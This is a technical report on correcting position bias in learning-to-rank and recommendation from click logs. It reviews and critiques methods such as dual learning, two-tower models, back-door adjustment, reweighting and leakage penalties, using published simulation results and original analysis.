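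The newest methods train a neural network to produce the bounds. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a network once, on synthetic data from a wide range of causal models with discrete variables, so analysts do not have to derive new bounds for every dataset and question. The survey *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar network by Javurek and colleagues that produces sensitivity bounds directly. It also describes IV-ICL, by Balazadeh and colleagues, which takes its interval from the quantiles of a probability distribution over possible effects.

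Speed could help an operator audit thousands of queries. But when several effects fit the data equally well, the probabilities the network assigns to them depend on the causal models used to train it. An interval made from those probabilities can exclude values consistent with the log, even when the log is very large. The bounds for the four values of Λ, by contrast, depend only on the click rates, the share of items on top and a limit that anyone can dispute.

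## Back-door adjustment for position bias, tested on simulated clicks

Nobody knows the true propensities behind a real click log, so researchers can't use one to check directly whether a correction for position bias has recovered them. They therefore test most corrections on clicks from simulated users, combined with real queries and documents and experts' relevance labels.

### How the simulations work

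The simulation that Ai and colleagues ran is typical. It starts from a public Yahoo dataset with 29,921 queries and 710,000 documents. Each document has 700 numerical features and a relevance grade from 0 to 4. Yahoo released no clicks with the data, so the researchers generate them:

1. Train a simple ranker on 1% of the labelled data and use it to rank the documents for each query. This ranker is the logging policy.
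2. Decide at random whether the simulated user examines each document. The probability depends only on the rank and comes from an eye-tracking study.
3. If the user examines a document of grade y, generate a click with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (2ʸ − 1)/15.

The last formula gives click probabilities of 10%, 16%, 28%, 52% and 100% for the five grades. The 10% represents mistaken clicks on irrelevant documents. The researchers then train a new ranker on the clicks and compare its rankings for unseen queries with the experts' grades. The usual measure is nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top ten results are ordered. The researchers can also compare the estimated propensities with the ones they used to generate the clicks.

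Ai and colleagues used this set-up to test their Dual Learning Algorithm (DLA), which learns relevance and propensities together. DLA alternates between estimating relevance by dividing clicks by the propensities and estimating the propensities by dividing clicks by relevance. It reached an nDCG@10 of 0.729, compared with 0.704 for training on raw clicks, 0.725 for training with propensities measured by shuffling the results, and 0.740 for training directly on the experts' labels.

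DLA also worked better when click behaviour changed. If position came to matter less after the shuffling experiment, the propensities measured in that experiment overcorrected, and the ranker trained with them did worse than one trained on raw clicks. DLA avoided this by re-estimating the propensities from the new clicks.

These simulated users behave exactly as DLA assumes, so the test can show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold for real users. The logging policy, which learned from only 1% of the labels, also ranks much worse than commercial search engines do.

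### When the logging policy is good

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* that a good logging policy makes two-tower models worse. If the policy puts relevant documents on top, position strongly predicts relevance, and the bias tower can learn this relationship more easily than the relevance tower can learn relevance from hundreds of features. With a perfect policy, the bias tower could explain all the clicks, and the relevance tower, which is the only one the operator keeps, could be useless.

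They propose two remedies:

- *Gradient reversal* gives the bias tower a second task, predicting a sign of relevance such as the click. Training then adjusts the tower in the direction that makes this prediction worse, to remove what the tower has learned about relevance.
- *Dropout* randomly replaces the bias tower's output with zero during training, so that the relevance tower has to explain some of the clicks alone.

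To test them, Zhang and colleagues ranked documents by a weighted mix of the experts' grade and random noise, with weights ranging from noise alone to the grade alone. The table shows nDCG@5, the same measure for the top five results, on the Yahoo data and on Web30K, a dataset from Microsoft's search engine Bing.

| Data and logged order | No correction | Two-tower | Gradient reversal | Dropout |
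|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, random | 0.663 | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.720 |
| Yahoo, by grade | 0.705 | 0.684 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| Web30K, random | 0.386 | 0.410 | 0.414 | 0.406 |
| Web30K, by grade | 0.419 | 0.333 | 0.416 | 0.412 |

The two-tower model gets worse when the logged order follows the grades, and does worse than a model with no correction. Both remedies recover most of the loss. But on Web30K, the uncorrected model does slightly better than either remedy, so there the remedies mainly undo the loss caused by adding a bias tower.

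That isn't surprising for dropout, because whenever it removes the bias tower's output, the relevance tower trains on uncorrected clicks. A higher dropout rate therefore moves the model closer to no correction. Gradient reversal has a related weakness when it uses clicks to indicate relevance. Position affects clicks, so the method also penalises the bias tower for learning the position effect it is meant to learn.

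Zhang and colleagues found that the best dropout rate was higher when position and relevance were more strongly correlated. An operator would have to find that rate without knowing the true relevance. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems* notes that existing methods typically tune such settings on either true relevance labels or biased clicks. It proposes removing the effect of position from the validation clicks before using them for tuning.

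The theory behind the remedies is weaker than the experiments. Zhang and colleagues show that when position and relevance are correlated, many combinations of the two towers can fit the clicks equally well. They then assume, without proof, that training reaches a bad combination because the bias tower learns faster. For dropout, they guarantee that the best rate does at least as well as no dropout, which is true of any method that can be switched off.

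They also ran a four-week live test of gradient reversal on the Chrome Web Store home page. Compared with the two-tower model already in use, gradient reversal raised the click rate by 2.90% and the number of users who clicked by 0.96%. Using no correction raised the click rate by 1.21% but lowered the number of users who clicked by 5.78%. So gradient reversal can help in practice, though a rise in clicks doesn't show that it worked by removing confounding.

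### Luo and colleagues' adjustment

Luo and colleagues approach the same problem through back-door adjustment. In the causal graph set out earlier, they write X for a document's features, K for its position, E for examination and C for the click. Their derivation compares two quantities:

P(E | K) = Σₓ P(E | x, K) P(x | K)
P(E | do(K)) = Σₓ P(E | x, K) P(x)

They argue that existing methods estimate the first quantity. By Bayes' rule, P(x | K) is proportional to P(x) × P(K | x), where P(K | x) is the probability that the policy puts a document with features x at position K. A good policy makes P(K | x) large for relevant documents at the top positions, which they say inflates the estimated propensity there. The second quantity is the adjustment formula, which weights documents by how common they are overall.

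To use the formula they need P(E | x, K), but the log doesn't record examination. They build a substitute in stages:

1. Train a neural network to predict the logging policy's score from a document's features. The network first encodes the features as a vector, then turns the vector into a score.
2. Freeze this network. Give each position its own vector, add it to the document's vector, and train only the position vectors, so that the output matches the propensities that DLA currently estimates.
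3. For each position, run the network on every document in a batch as if it had appeared there, and average the outputs. This average is the adjusted propensity.
4. Use the adjusted propensities to weight the clicks, update the ranker, and repeat.

Freezing the network is essential. When Luo and colleagues instead trained the ranker and a feature-dependent propensity model alternately on clicks, the estimated propensity ended up far lower at rank 1 than at rank 9, and the ranker stopped improving.

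They tested the method on the Yahoo data and on Istella-S, which has 33,000 queries and 3.4 million documents from an Italian search engine. In the online simulation, the latest ranker replaces the logging policy every 2,500 training steps, so the policy improves during training. In the offline simulation, the policy is a fixed, weak ranker trained on 1% of the labels. The table shows nDCG@10.

| Method | Yahoo, online | Istella-S, online | Yahoo, offline | Istella-S, offline |
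|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 0.750 | 0.712 | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| DLA with the adjustment | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.762 | 0.720 |
| Propensities from randomised results | 0.767 | 0.720 | 0.763 | 0.723 |

The adjusted method comes close to randomisation in all four columns without shuffling anyone's results. Luo and colleagues attribute its lead of 0.001 in the first column to the variance that randomisation introduces, and the lead can't mean that the method beats the true propensities. In the same column, a competing method called Vectorization, which represents relevance and examination as vectors instead of single numbers, scored 0.753, slightly higher than DLA. With no correction, the online scores were 0.723 on Yahoo and 0.683 on Istella-S.

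If confounding by a good policy fully explained the adjustment's gains, they should be larger online than offline. The gain over DLA is larger online on Yahoo (0.018, against 0.004 offline), but not on Istella-S (0.006, against 0.007 offline). The propensity estimates are more direct evidence of confounding. Under a strong policy on Yahoo, DLA greatly overestimated the propensity for the top ranks, while the adjusted estimates stayed close to the true values.

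By contrast, *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024) found that neither dropout nor a version of this adjustment improved a two-tower model on Baidu's real log.

### Testing the derivation

The analysis in this part is original, apart from the results credited to others. In Luo and colleagues' graph, examination depends only on position, so P(E | x, K) is the same for every x. It can be taken outside both sums, and what remains in each sum adds up to 1. Therefore

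P(E | K) = P(E | do(K))

and the adjustment has nothing to correct. In the earlier list example, users examine 80% of the items on top, whether the logging policy or a random shuffle put them there.

The back-door path that Luo and colleagues name runs from position back to the features and on to the click. It doesn't extend to examination, because it would have to pass through the click, a collider that blocks it. One step of their derivation also assumes that features influence examination, but their graph has no arrow between the two.

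They describe existing methods as estimating P(E | K) from clicked items only. But in this model users click only on documents they have examined, so the probability of examination among clicked items is 1 at every rank.

The overestimation in their experiments is real, but the confounding concerns clicks. If relevance means the chance of a click once the user has looked, then

P(C | K) = P(E | K) × average relevance of the documents at K
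P(C | do(K)) = P(E | K) × average relevance of all documents

These differ whenever the policy ranks documents by relevance. Logs don't record examination, so an analyst has to infer it from clicks, and the inference goes wrong if they mistake the top documents' high relevance for a high rate of examination. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank Needs Unconfounded Propensity Estimation* (Luo, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes this confounding, in the abstract of the published version, as an effect of relevance on both a result's rank and its chance of a click.

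### Why the adjustment can still work

The method's second stage explains its success better than the derivation does. In the simplest case, the frozen network adds its inputs. The document's vector already contributes the logging score, so the position vectors only have to supply the rest of DLA's estimate. Averaging over documents then leaves only the part that comes from position. In effect, the method subtracts the logging score from the estimated propensity on a logarithmic scale.

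In the list example, the raw click rates suggest that users examine the top half 6.6 times as often as the bottom half. But items in the top half are 3.3 times as attractive on average (0.46 against 0.14). If the logging scores differ by the logarithm of 3.3, the subtraction reduces the estimated ratio to 6.6 / 3.3 = 2, which is the true ratio.

But this depends on the scale of the scores. If every logging score were doubled, the ranking and clicks would stay the same, but the method would divide by 3.3², or about 10.8, and estimate that users look at the top only 0.6 times as often as the bottom. It would also give 0.6 with the original scores if DLA's estimate had been correct. A real network is not purely additive, so the errors may be smaller, but the procedure does not ensure that it subtracts the right amount.

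In Luo and colleagues' comparisons, the choice of score mattered. When they trained the first stage to predict 1/K instead of the logging score, online nDCG@10 on Yahoo fell from 0.768 to 0.762, and with another function of rank it fell to 0.760. Operators can record the logging scores, but public logs may not contain them. Baidu's log has none, so De Haan and Hager had to predict positions instead.

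### Can joint learning correct itself?

Ai and colleagues derived a formula for the error in DLA's propensities when the ranker is held fixed. Roughly,

estimated propensity ratio = true ratio × (true relevance ratio ÷ ranker's relevance ratio)

where each ratio compares the same two ranks. The estimate is therefore wrong only to the extent that the ranker misjudges how relevance differs between them.

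DLA starts with a ranker that treats every document as equally relevant, so its first estimate of the propensities comes from the raw click rates. We can follow what happens next in a simplified version of DLA applied to the list example, where the true propensity ratio is 2 and relevant items are truly five times as attractive as irrelevant ones:

| Round | Propensity, top ÷ bottom | Attractiveness, relevant ÷ irrelevant |
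|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Truth | 2 | 5 |

The estimated effect of position is too large at first, but the error shrinks every round. The policy sometimes ranks relevant items low and irrelevant ones high, and these cases gradually separate the effect of position from that of relevance. No explicit adjustment for the logging policy is needed.

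Either of two changes to the example would stop the correction. If the policy put every relevant item on top and every irrelevant one below, the first round would give a propensity ratio of 10 and an attractiveness ratio of 1, and further rounds would change neither. Zhang and colleagues warned about this useless relevance tower, which is a failure of identifiability. If the ranker had no feature that distinguished relevant from irrelevant items, its attractiveness ratio would stay at 1 and the propensity ratio at 6.6, no matter how many rounds it ran.

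### Correct models and misspecified ones

Hager and colleagues make a related objection to the confounding explanation. A two-tower model predicts clicks from both the features and the position, so it already conditions on the confounder and blocks the back-door path. Yet they too found that two-tower models did worse on logs from better policies. To explain this, they examine how training affects the model's errors.

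Let π(d, k | q) be the probability that the policy shows document d at rank k for query q, and let ε(q, d, k) be the true click probability minus the model's prediction. For a model with a separate relevance parameter for each document, training stops only when

Σₖ π(d, k | q) ε(q, d, k) = 0 for every document and query
Σ_q P(q) Σ_d π(d, k | q) ε(q, d, k) = 0 for every rank

The logging policy only weights the errors. If the model can match the true click probabilities exactly, every error is zero at the best fit, so the weights make no difference. Given enough data, the logging policy therefore has no effect on the estimates of a correct, identified model, which is Hager and colleagues' first lemma.

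A *misspecified* model cannot match the true click probabilities, so training can only make its errors cancel on average. Which errors cancel depends on which documents the policy showed at which ranks. Suppose the model underestimates clicks on a certain kind of document, and the policy usually puts such documents on top. Raising the bias parameter for the top rank then reduces the average error there, even though position didn't cause the error. By the second lemma, a policy can bias the estimates in this way even when the model is identified. Misspecification can cause some bias even under random rankings, and an uneven policy can add to it.

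Hager and colleagues tested both lemmas on the Bing data, using one million simulated sessions for training. Their policy showed a random ranking with probability τ and a fixed ranking otherwise. To test correctly specified models, they generated relevance from the features with a formula that the relevance tower could learn, and clicks from a two-tower model. The towers recovered the position effects perfectly even when τ was 0, so that each query always had the same ranking. Models with a separate parameter for each document needed some randomness, as the identifiability theory predicts. Once a model was identified, the amount of randomness made no difference.

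They then broke the models in three ways:

- They gave the model a linear relevance tower when true relevance was a nonlinear function of the features.
- They let the logging policy use all 136 features but gave the two-tower model only the first 100.
- They had the policy sort documents by the experts' labels, as Zhang and colleagues did.

In each case the estimated position effects were slightly wrong under fully random rankings and grew worse as the rankings became more fixed. They were just as far off when the policy was designed to put the worst documents first. The size of the error therefore depends on how unevenly the policy distributes documents across ranks, and on whether that pattern matches the model's errors.

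### Was the original result an artefact?

Sorting by expert labels is a subtle case of an omitted feature. The features in these datasets can't fully predict the labels, so a policy that sorts by the labels uses information that the new model never receives. When Hager and colleagues replaced this policy with a neural network trained to predict the labels from the features, the policy's quality had a much smaller effect. In a conference poster, they call Zhang and colleagues' results "mostly a simulation artifact" and advise researchers never to build a logging policy by sorting on expert labels.

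It is fair to attribute the size of the effect mostly to the simulation, but the mechanism also occurs outside simulations. Real policies often use signals that a later model lacks, such as business rules or features that a team has since dropped. Sorting by the true labels is an extreme case of this.

Zhang and colleagues' simulation also has a mismatch, unrelated to labels, between how clicks are generated and how they are modeled. Simulated users examine rank k with probability 1/k, and the click probability is the product of examination and relevance. The two-tower model instead adds the two effects before converting the sum to a probability. Moving a document from rank 2 to rank 1 doubles its click probability, which multiplies the odds of a click by 2.1 for a document of grade 0 (from 5% to 10%) and by 3.1 for one of grade 3 (from 26% to 52%). The bias tower has only one number per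 rank and can't fit both, so the model is misspecified even when the order is random.

In Luo and colleagues' online simulation, the logging policy is an earlier version of the ranker and uses the same features, so the criticism of label sorting doesn't apply. DLA still overestimated the propensities. Slow convergence is one possible cause, since the early rounds in the list example show the same error. Their experiments don't separate it from other kinds of misspecification.

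### Reweighting the log

Hager and colleagues recommend fixing the model first and checking whether its remaining errors correlate with where the policy places documents. If the model can't be fixed, they suggest weighting each logged display by 1/π(d, k | q), so that a document counts equally at every rank. This weighting corrects for which documents the policy put at each rank, whereas ordinary inverse propensity weighting corrects for how often users look at that rank.

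In the list example, inverse propensity weighting gives the same result as back-door adjustment for relevance. Relevant items appear on top 90% of the time, so their displays get a weight of 1/0.9 on top and 1/0.1 below. For irrelevant items, the two weights are swapped. The weighted click rates are 0.24 on top and 0.12 below, so even a model with no relevance feature recovers the true ratio of 2. The method requires only the frequency with which each document appeared at each rank, which Hager and colleagues obtained by counting.

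In all three of their misspecified simulations, reweighting made the estimates nearly independent of the policy whenever the rankings contained some randomness. The small bias from the misspecification remained.

With little randomness, the weights become very uneven. If a policy shuffles 25 documents in 1% of sessions, a document has a 1 in 2,500 chance of appearing at any particular rank other than its usual one, and each such display gets a weight of 2,500. A few chance clicks can then dominate the estimate. If the policy is deterministic, each document appears at its usual rank with probability 1, so every logged display has a weight of 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

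## Bounding and penalising leakage during training

Reweighting a log changes how much each click counts. A developer can instead change what training rewards, by adding a *leakage penalty* to the ranking loss:

training objective = ranking loss + λ × estimated leakage

The ranking loss is low when the model fits the clicks well. The penalty is high when the model's scores or representations carry a lot of information about the sensitive variable. λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for less leakage. When λ is zero, training is unchanged. When λ is very large, the model with the lowest total loss gives every item the same score, which leaks nothing but is useless for ranking.

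The measure of leakage matters even more than λ. In the list example, even a perfect representation shares some information with examination, so a penalty on plain mutual information would push the model away from relevance. Researchers working on click logs have therefore penalised conditional mutual information instead.

### InfoRank

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRank*, treat position bias and popularity bias, the tendency of popular items to collect more clicks than they merit, as effects of one variable O. It is 1 if the user observed the item and 0 otherwise. Their network takes an input X, made up of user features, item features and position, and produces two probabilities: that the user observes the item, and that the item is relevant given O and X. The product of the two is the predicted click probability. With R for relevance, training minimises

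click prediction loss + η × I(R; O | X)

The penalty is zero when switching O from 0 to 1 leaves the relevance output unchanged. If the output is 0.6 with O = 1 and 0.2 with O = 0, and both values of O are equally likely, the penalty for that item is 0.086 nats.

Jin and colleagues had no record of what users observed, so they set O to 1 if the network's predicted probability of observation exceeded 0.5. The penalty therefore compares two outputs of the same model, without checking either against what users looked at.

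The penalty does not rule out a ranker with no correction, as a simple example shows (this is original analysis). A model that sets every observation probability to 1 and uses the raw click rate as relevance fits the clicks perfectly and has a penalty of zero. Yet it scores the two equally relevant recipes from the earlier example 0.40 and 0.20, depending on where the logging policy showed them.

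Jin and colleagues tested the method on simulated clicks, using their own attention-based ranker and a plain neural network. They simulated some clicks with the position-based model and others with the *user browsing model*, in which examination also depends on where the user last clicked. The table shows nDCG@10 on the Yahoo data. "Best rival" is the best earlier correction they tried with the same ranker.

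| Click model and ranker | Raw clicks | Best rival | InfoRank | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based, attention | 0.725 | 0.740 | 0.772 | 0.795 |
| Position-based, plain network | 0.711 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.737 |
| User browsing, attention | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.779 | 0.795 |
| User browsing, plain network | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.737 |

The advantage is large with the attention ranker and close to zero with the plain network. The baselines for the attention ranker were also weaker, since Jin and colleagues did not combine that ranker with DLA.

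They also trained a version without the penalty. Adding the penalty reduced the gap between the relevance outputs for O = 1 and O = 0, but the penalty directly minimises that gap. The reduction was smaller for position-based clicks, which they attribute to examination depending only on position in that setting.

### Separate budgets for examination and trust

Gong and colleagues, whose definition of disentanglement and adjustment identity came up earlier, give each bias channel its own penalty. They minimise

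ranking loss + Σ_B λ_B × Î_B

where B is examination or trust, Î_B is the estimated leakage for that channel, and the ranking loss uses inverse propensity weights. Each channel has a budget ε_B, by default 0.01 nats, and training adjusts the penalty weights as it goes:

λ_B ← max(0, λ_B + step size × (Î_B − ε_B))

The penalty weight λ rises while estimated leakage is over budget and falls once it is under, so a developer can choose a tolerable amount of leakage instead of guessing λ.

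For examination, the estimate is a difference between two entropies:

I(score; E | X, K) = H(E | X, K) − H(E | score, X, K)

E is 1 if the user examined the item, X is the context (query, document and user features) and K is the position. Since E has only two values, each entropy can be computed from a single probability. Suppose a propensity model predicts a 0.5 probability of examination without the item's score, and 0.8 or 0.2, equally often, with it. The entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500 nats, so the estimated leakage is 0.193 nats. This is much simpler than training an extra network to estimate mutual information. The trust estimate is computed the same way, but with a summary of the top-ranked scores instead of the item's own score.

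Some versions of the method add a *doubly robust* correction. It starts from a predicted loss m and uses the examined items to correct it:

estimated loss = average of [ m + (E / e) × (actual loss − m) ]

Here e is the examination propensity. The estimate is correct on average if either e or m is correct. Suppose the true loss is 0.6 and users examine half the items. If e is correctly 0.5 but m is wrongly 0.4, the estimate averages 0.4 + (0.5/0.5) × 0.2 = 0.6. If m is correctly 0.6 but e is wrongly 0.25, the correction averages zero and the estimate again averages 0.6. If both are wrong, the estimate averages 0.4 + (0.5/0.25) × 0.2 = 0.8.

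The formula needs E for each impression, which is available in a simulator but not in a click log. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2022) instead uses the expected examination at each rank. In experiments, that estimator needed several orders of magnitude less data than inverse propensity weighting to reach its best performance.

### Bounding the loss

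Gong and colleagues also try to prove that low leakage guarantees a good ranker. They compare the average loss under the log with the average loss under a *target*, an ideal setting in which a bias channel behaves differently. One bound limits the gap between these losses in terms of how much the channel's behaviour differs between the two settings, and another limits that difference in terms of leakage. The tests of both bounds below are original to this report.

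The loss bound is

|L_target − L_log| ≤ 2 L_max × √( ½ × average of D( p_log(B | X, K) ‖ p_target(B | X, K) ) )

L_max is the largest possible loss and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats. The proof has three main steps:

1. The average loss can change only as much as the click probabilities do. The measure of change is *total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.
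2. The two settings differ only in the channel, so the clicks cannot differ by more than the channel does.
3. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(D/2).

Each step is valid. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the loss is never negative.

For position bias, the natural target is a world where users examine every item. Unexamined items have probability zero under this target but are common in the log, so the divergence contains the term p_log(E = 0) × log [ p_log(E = 0) / 0 ], which is infinite. The bound is still true, but it doesn't limit the gap.

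We can fix this in two ways. In the list example, users do not examine 20% of items on top and 60% of those below, or 40% on average. If we drop the needless factor of 2 and stop before Pinsker's inequality, the gap in loss is at most 0.4 × L_max. We can also swap the two distributions inside the divergence, because total variation is the same in both directions, and this gives a finite bound of 0.53 × L_max. For comparison, a model that predicts no clicks anywhere has a squared error equal to the click rate, which is 0.212 in the log and would be 0.30 if users examined everything, a gap of 0.088.

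Gong and colleagues also use a *position-only* target, in which examination at each position has the same overall frequency as in the log but depends on nothing else. With this target, the average divergence is I(E; X | K), the conditional mutual information defined earlier. They take a value of zero to mean that position bias is gone.

But under pure position bias, examination depends only on position, so I(E; X | K) is already zero and the target is identical to the log. A ranker trained on raw clicks still scores the two recipes differently. I(E; X | K) measures departures from the position-based model, such as large pictures drawing the eye at any rank, rather than position bias itself. It is useful for checking whether one propensity per position is enough.

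### Bounding the divergence by leakage

For the leakage bound, let S be a bias source, such as the page design. Gong and colleagues assume that, for some constant c between 0 and 1,

D( P(B | X, K) ‖ Q(B | X, K) ) ≤ c × I_P(S; B | X, K)

for any two distributions P and Q of the source and context that pass through the same channel. They then take P to be the log and Q the target.

Suppose users examine 40% of items when the page shows small pictures and 80% when it shows large ones. If the log contains only small pictures and the target only large ones, the examination rates differ. But picture size never varies in the log, so it shares no information with examination there, and the right side is zero. The same problem arises for any channel that responds to its source. The assumption therefore holds for every P and Q only when the source has no effect on the channel, and then there is no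 bias to bound.

It also fails in less extreme cases. In the last column of the table, large pictures appear on 10% of pages in the log and 90% in the target. Values are in nats.

| | Small in log, large in target | 10% large in log, 90% in target |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in examination | 0.382 | 0.234 |
| Information between picture size and examination in the log | 0 | 0.030 |
| Divergence in picture size | Infinite | 1.758 |

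Gong and colleagues call their assumption a strong data-processing inequality, but the standard one has a different right side. As a physics paper, *Information causality does not single out the set of quantum correlations* (2026), states it,

D( P_B ‖ Q_B ) ≤ η × D( P_S ‖ Q_S )

where η is at most 1. Both sides compare P with Q. Passing through a noisy channel cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the first row of the table can never exceed the third. The inequality is "strong" when η is below 1.

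One version uses mutual information, but on both sides of the inequality. If a variable V affects B only through S, then I(V; B) ≤ η × I(V; S). *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints* (2014) proves that the best constant is the same as for divergence when the distribution of S is fixed. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) extends such limits to networks of variables and also covers total variation, so it would be a better starting point for a repaired bound.

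Even the correct inequality would not cover the target in which users examine everything. The proof changes the source's distribution and keeps the channel's response to the source fixed, but making users examine everything changes that response.

Gong and colleagues combine the two bounds and describe a leakage budget as a certificate on the gap in loss. Without the leakage bound, staying within the budget does not guarantee anything about the loss. They also state a version that uses their disentanglement measure. As explained earlier, that measure can be zero for every ranker, even though the model that predicts no clicks has a gap of 0.088.

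### What the penalty measures

This part is also original analysis. The leakage in the combined bound is I(S; B | X, K), the information between a bias source and a channel. It depends on the old policy, the page design and the users' behaviour, which are all fixed when training starts, so changing the new ranker's parameters cannot reduce it.

The estimator in the experiments uses the ranking score instead, which training can change. But a ranker computes its score from X. Once we know X, learning the score adds nothing, so

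H(E | score, X, K) = H(E | X, K)

and I(score; E | X, K) is exactly zero. This holds for a perfect ranker, for one trained on raw clicks, and for one that sorts items alphabetically. Adding random noise to the scores would not help either. In Gong and colleagues' simulator, position and features alone determine the probability of examination, so nothing else can share information with examination once we know both.

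The trust estimate is less clear-cut because the top-ranked scores depend on competing documents, whose features may not be part of X. If X covers the whole list, that information is zero too.

The measured leakage can still be above zero because the two entropies come from fitted probabilities, which can differ if the propensity model fits badly or has too little data. They can also differ if averaging over scores also averages over features. Suppose that at one position users examine 90% of items with large pictures and 50% of the rest, and that the score reveals which items have large pictures. Averaging over all items gives a probability of 0.7 and an entropy of 0.611 nats. Conditioning on the score gives an average entropy of 0.509 nats. The estimated leakage is therefore 0.10 nats, ten times the default budget, although the true value is zero.

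In this case the estimator has measured I(score; E | K), which does not hold the features fixed. Penalising it pushes the ranker to ignore picture size. That helps if large pictures only attract attention, but hurts if they also indicate a better page.

### Results on simulated clicks

The penalty may still improve rankings, whatever it measures. Gong and colleagues tested it on Yahoo and on MSLR-WEB30K, the Bing dataset called Web30K above. The table shows nDCG@10 under position bias alone.

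| Method | MSLR-WEB30K | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.343 | 0.715 |
| Pairwise debiasing | 0.331 | 0.751 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.391 | 0.750 |
| DLA | 0.391 | 0.748 |
| With leakage penalty | 0.406 | 0.756 |

The penalised ranker's gain is respectable on MSLR-WEB30K but small on Yahoo. On Yahoo, it and inverse propensity weighting both score 0.460 for the top ten on expected reciprocal rank, another measure of ranking quality. The tables have no confidence intervals.

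In a second test on Yahoo, trust also multiplied the click probability, by more at higher ranks and for items with higher logging scores. DLA scored 0.715, and the doubly robust correction without a penalty scored only 0.717. Penalising examination raised the score to 0.736, and penalising trust raised it to 0.740.

This trust bias is easier to correct than the kind Vardasbi and colleagues describe, which no weighting can remove. Here, a relevant and an irrelevant item with the same rank and logging score get the same boost, so dividing by the right factor would remove it.

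The advantage also depends on how strong trust is. With half the original strength, DLA and the penalised methods performed about equally. At the highest strength, DLA scored 0.61 and the penalised versions 0.60 and 0.57. Gong and colleagues attribute this result to penalties that were too strong for that setting. But budgets were meant to spare developers from tuning penalty weights by hand, and an operator with real users doesn't know how strong trust is.

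Two other measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. The average error in the estimated examination probabilities fell from 0.248 with DLA to 0.237, which is still large for a probability. On Yahoo, the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision, rose from 1,900 to 2,520 during training, compared with a rise from 1,880 to 2,100 for DLA. More even weights make estimates less noisy, but a larger effective sample size doesn't show that the weights correct for bias, because giving every click the same weight would maximise it without correcting anything.

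The results are some evidence that the penalty helps on clicks like these, but they don't support the theory behind it. If examination depends only on position, as in the position-based model, then both measures of leakage, I(E; X | K) and I(score; E | X, K), are zero before training, so reducing them can't explain the gain on MSLR-WEB30K. The penalty more likely acts as regularisation, a general constraint that keeps a model from fitting noise. Penalising the scores for predicting a random variable would test this. Gong and colleagues did not compare their method with InfoRank either, so it is unknown whether the causal framework improves on the observational penalty.

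### Item features that only reflect the user

In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) use a penalty with a more modest aim, which they tested on Spotify's listeners. They address item features that predict clicks or plays only because of whom the old system showed the item to. For example, if a music service mostly recommended one record label's songs to people who rarely skip anything, a model might learn that the label prevents skips and then recommend its songs to everyone.

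They split an item into a causal part, which affects the outcome, and a non-causal part, and make two assumptions:

- Once we know the user and the causal part, the non-causal part has no further bearing on the outcome.
- The non-causal part contains information about the user that the causal part lacks: I(non-causal part; user | causal part) > 0.

The second condition, called *unique spurious leakage*, is a form of observational leakage because it concerns dependence in the log. The causal content comes from the first assumption. Nobody has to label which features belong to which part, but the log must record the user characteristics that cause the confounding.

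The method looks for an item representation with a high value of

I(representation; outcome | user) − λ × I(representation; user)

Under the first assumption, adding the non-causal part to the causal part leaves the first term unchanged, and under the second assumption, it increases the second term. So for any positive λ, the causal part alone gives a better objective value than the complete item.

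The penalty also applies to the causal part, though, because people really do differ in what they like. Felekis and colleagues prove that a small enough λ leaves the causal part intact. Their appendix has a linear example with normally distributed variables. If we set all its coefficients and variances to 1, the causal part carries 0.347 nats about the outcome and 0.347 about the user, so an empty representation scores higher once λ exceeds 1. They derive a threshold from the point where adding a little noise starts to raise the score. That threshold is 2 in this case, which is too high because the empty representation already scores higher when λ is between 1 and 2. They advise raising λ from zero and stopping before accuracy on ordinary validation data drops too far.

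The case for a penalty is also weaker with unlimited data. By the first assumption, a perfect predictor that sees the user and the causal part gains nothing from the non-causal part, so ordinary training would also teach the model to ignore it. The model may still rely on this shortcut when data are scarce, when it fits the user's true effect poorly, or when the log lacks some user characteristics, all of which are common.

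The penalty uses a second network, the critic, which is trained to distinguish real item-user pairs from random ones. Gradient reversal trains the item representation to be less useful to the critic. A lower and an upper estimate of the mutual information are tracked. In Spotify's system, the upper estimate with the penalty was at most a fifth of the lower estimate without it, which implies that the mutual information fell at least fivefold. This inference requires a good critic, because a weak one can make the upper estimate too low.

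The scoring model still receives the user's characteristics directly. If these include gender, the score can depend on it, so the method does not prevent direct leakage from a protected attribute.

In a simulation with five causal and five non-causal features, Felekis and colleagues replaced the non-causal features with new random values and checked whether predictions changed. The ordinary model's predictions changed, while the penalised model's hardly did. The two models were about equally accurate. This test intervenes on the inputs, unlike a mutual information estimate.

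A harder experiment combined real user and video features from KuaiRand, a video recommendation dataset, with simulated clicks. The researchers gave each video a meaningless code from 1 to 16. The code was strongly related to how readily the user clicked in the training data, but was random in the shifted test data. The table shows AUC, the probability that a model scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one.

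| Method | Code related to user | Code random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.7249 | 0.6914 |
| With penalty | 0.7218 | 0.7212 |
| Ordinary model trained with random codes | 0.7243 | 0.7243 |

The penalty recovers about nine tenths of the loss, and lowers performance by 0.003 when the code stays informative. It does not require specifying which feature is the shortcut. However, the test was favourable because the critic received the user features used to build the shortcut, so the confounder was fully observed.

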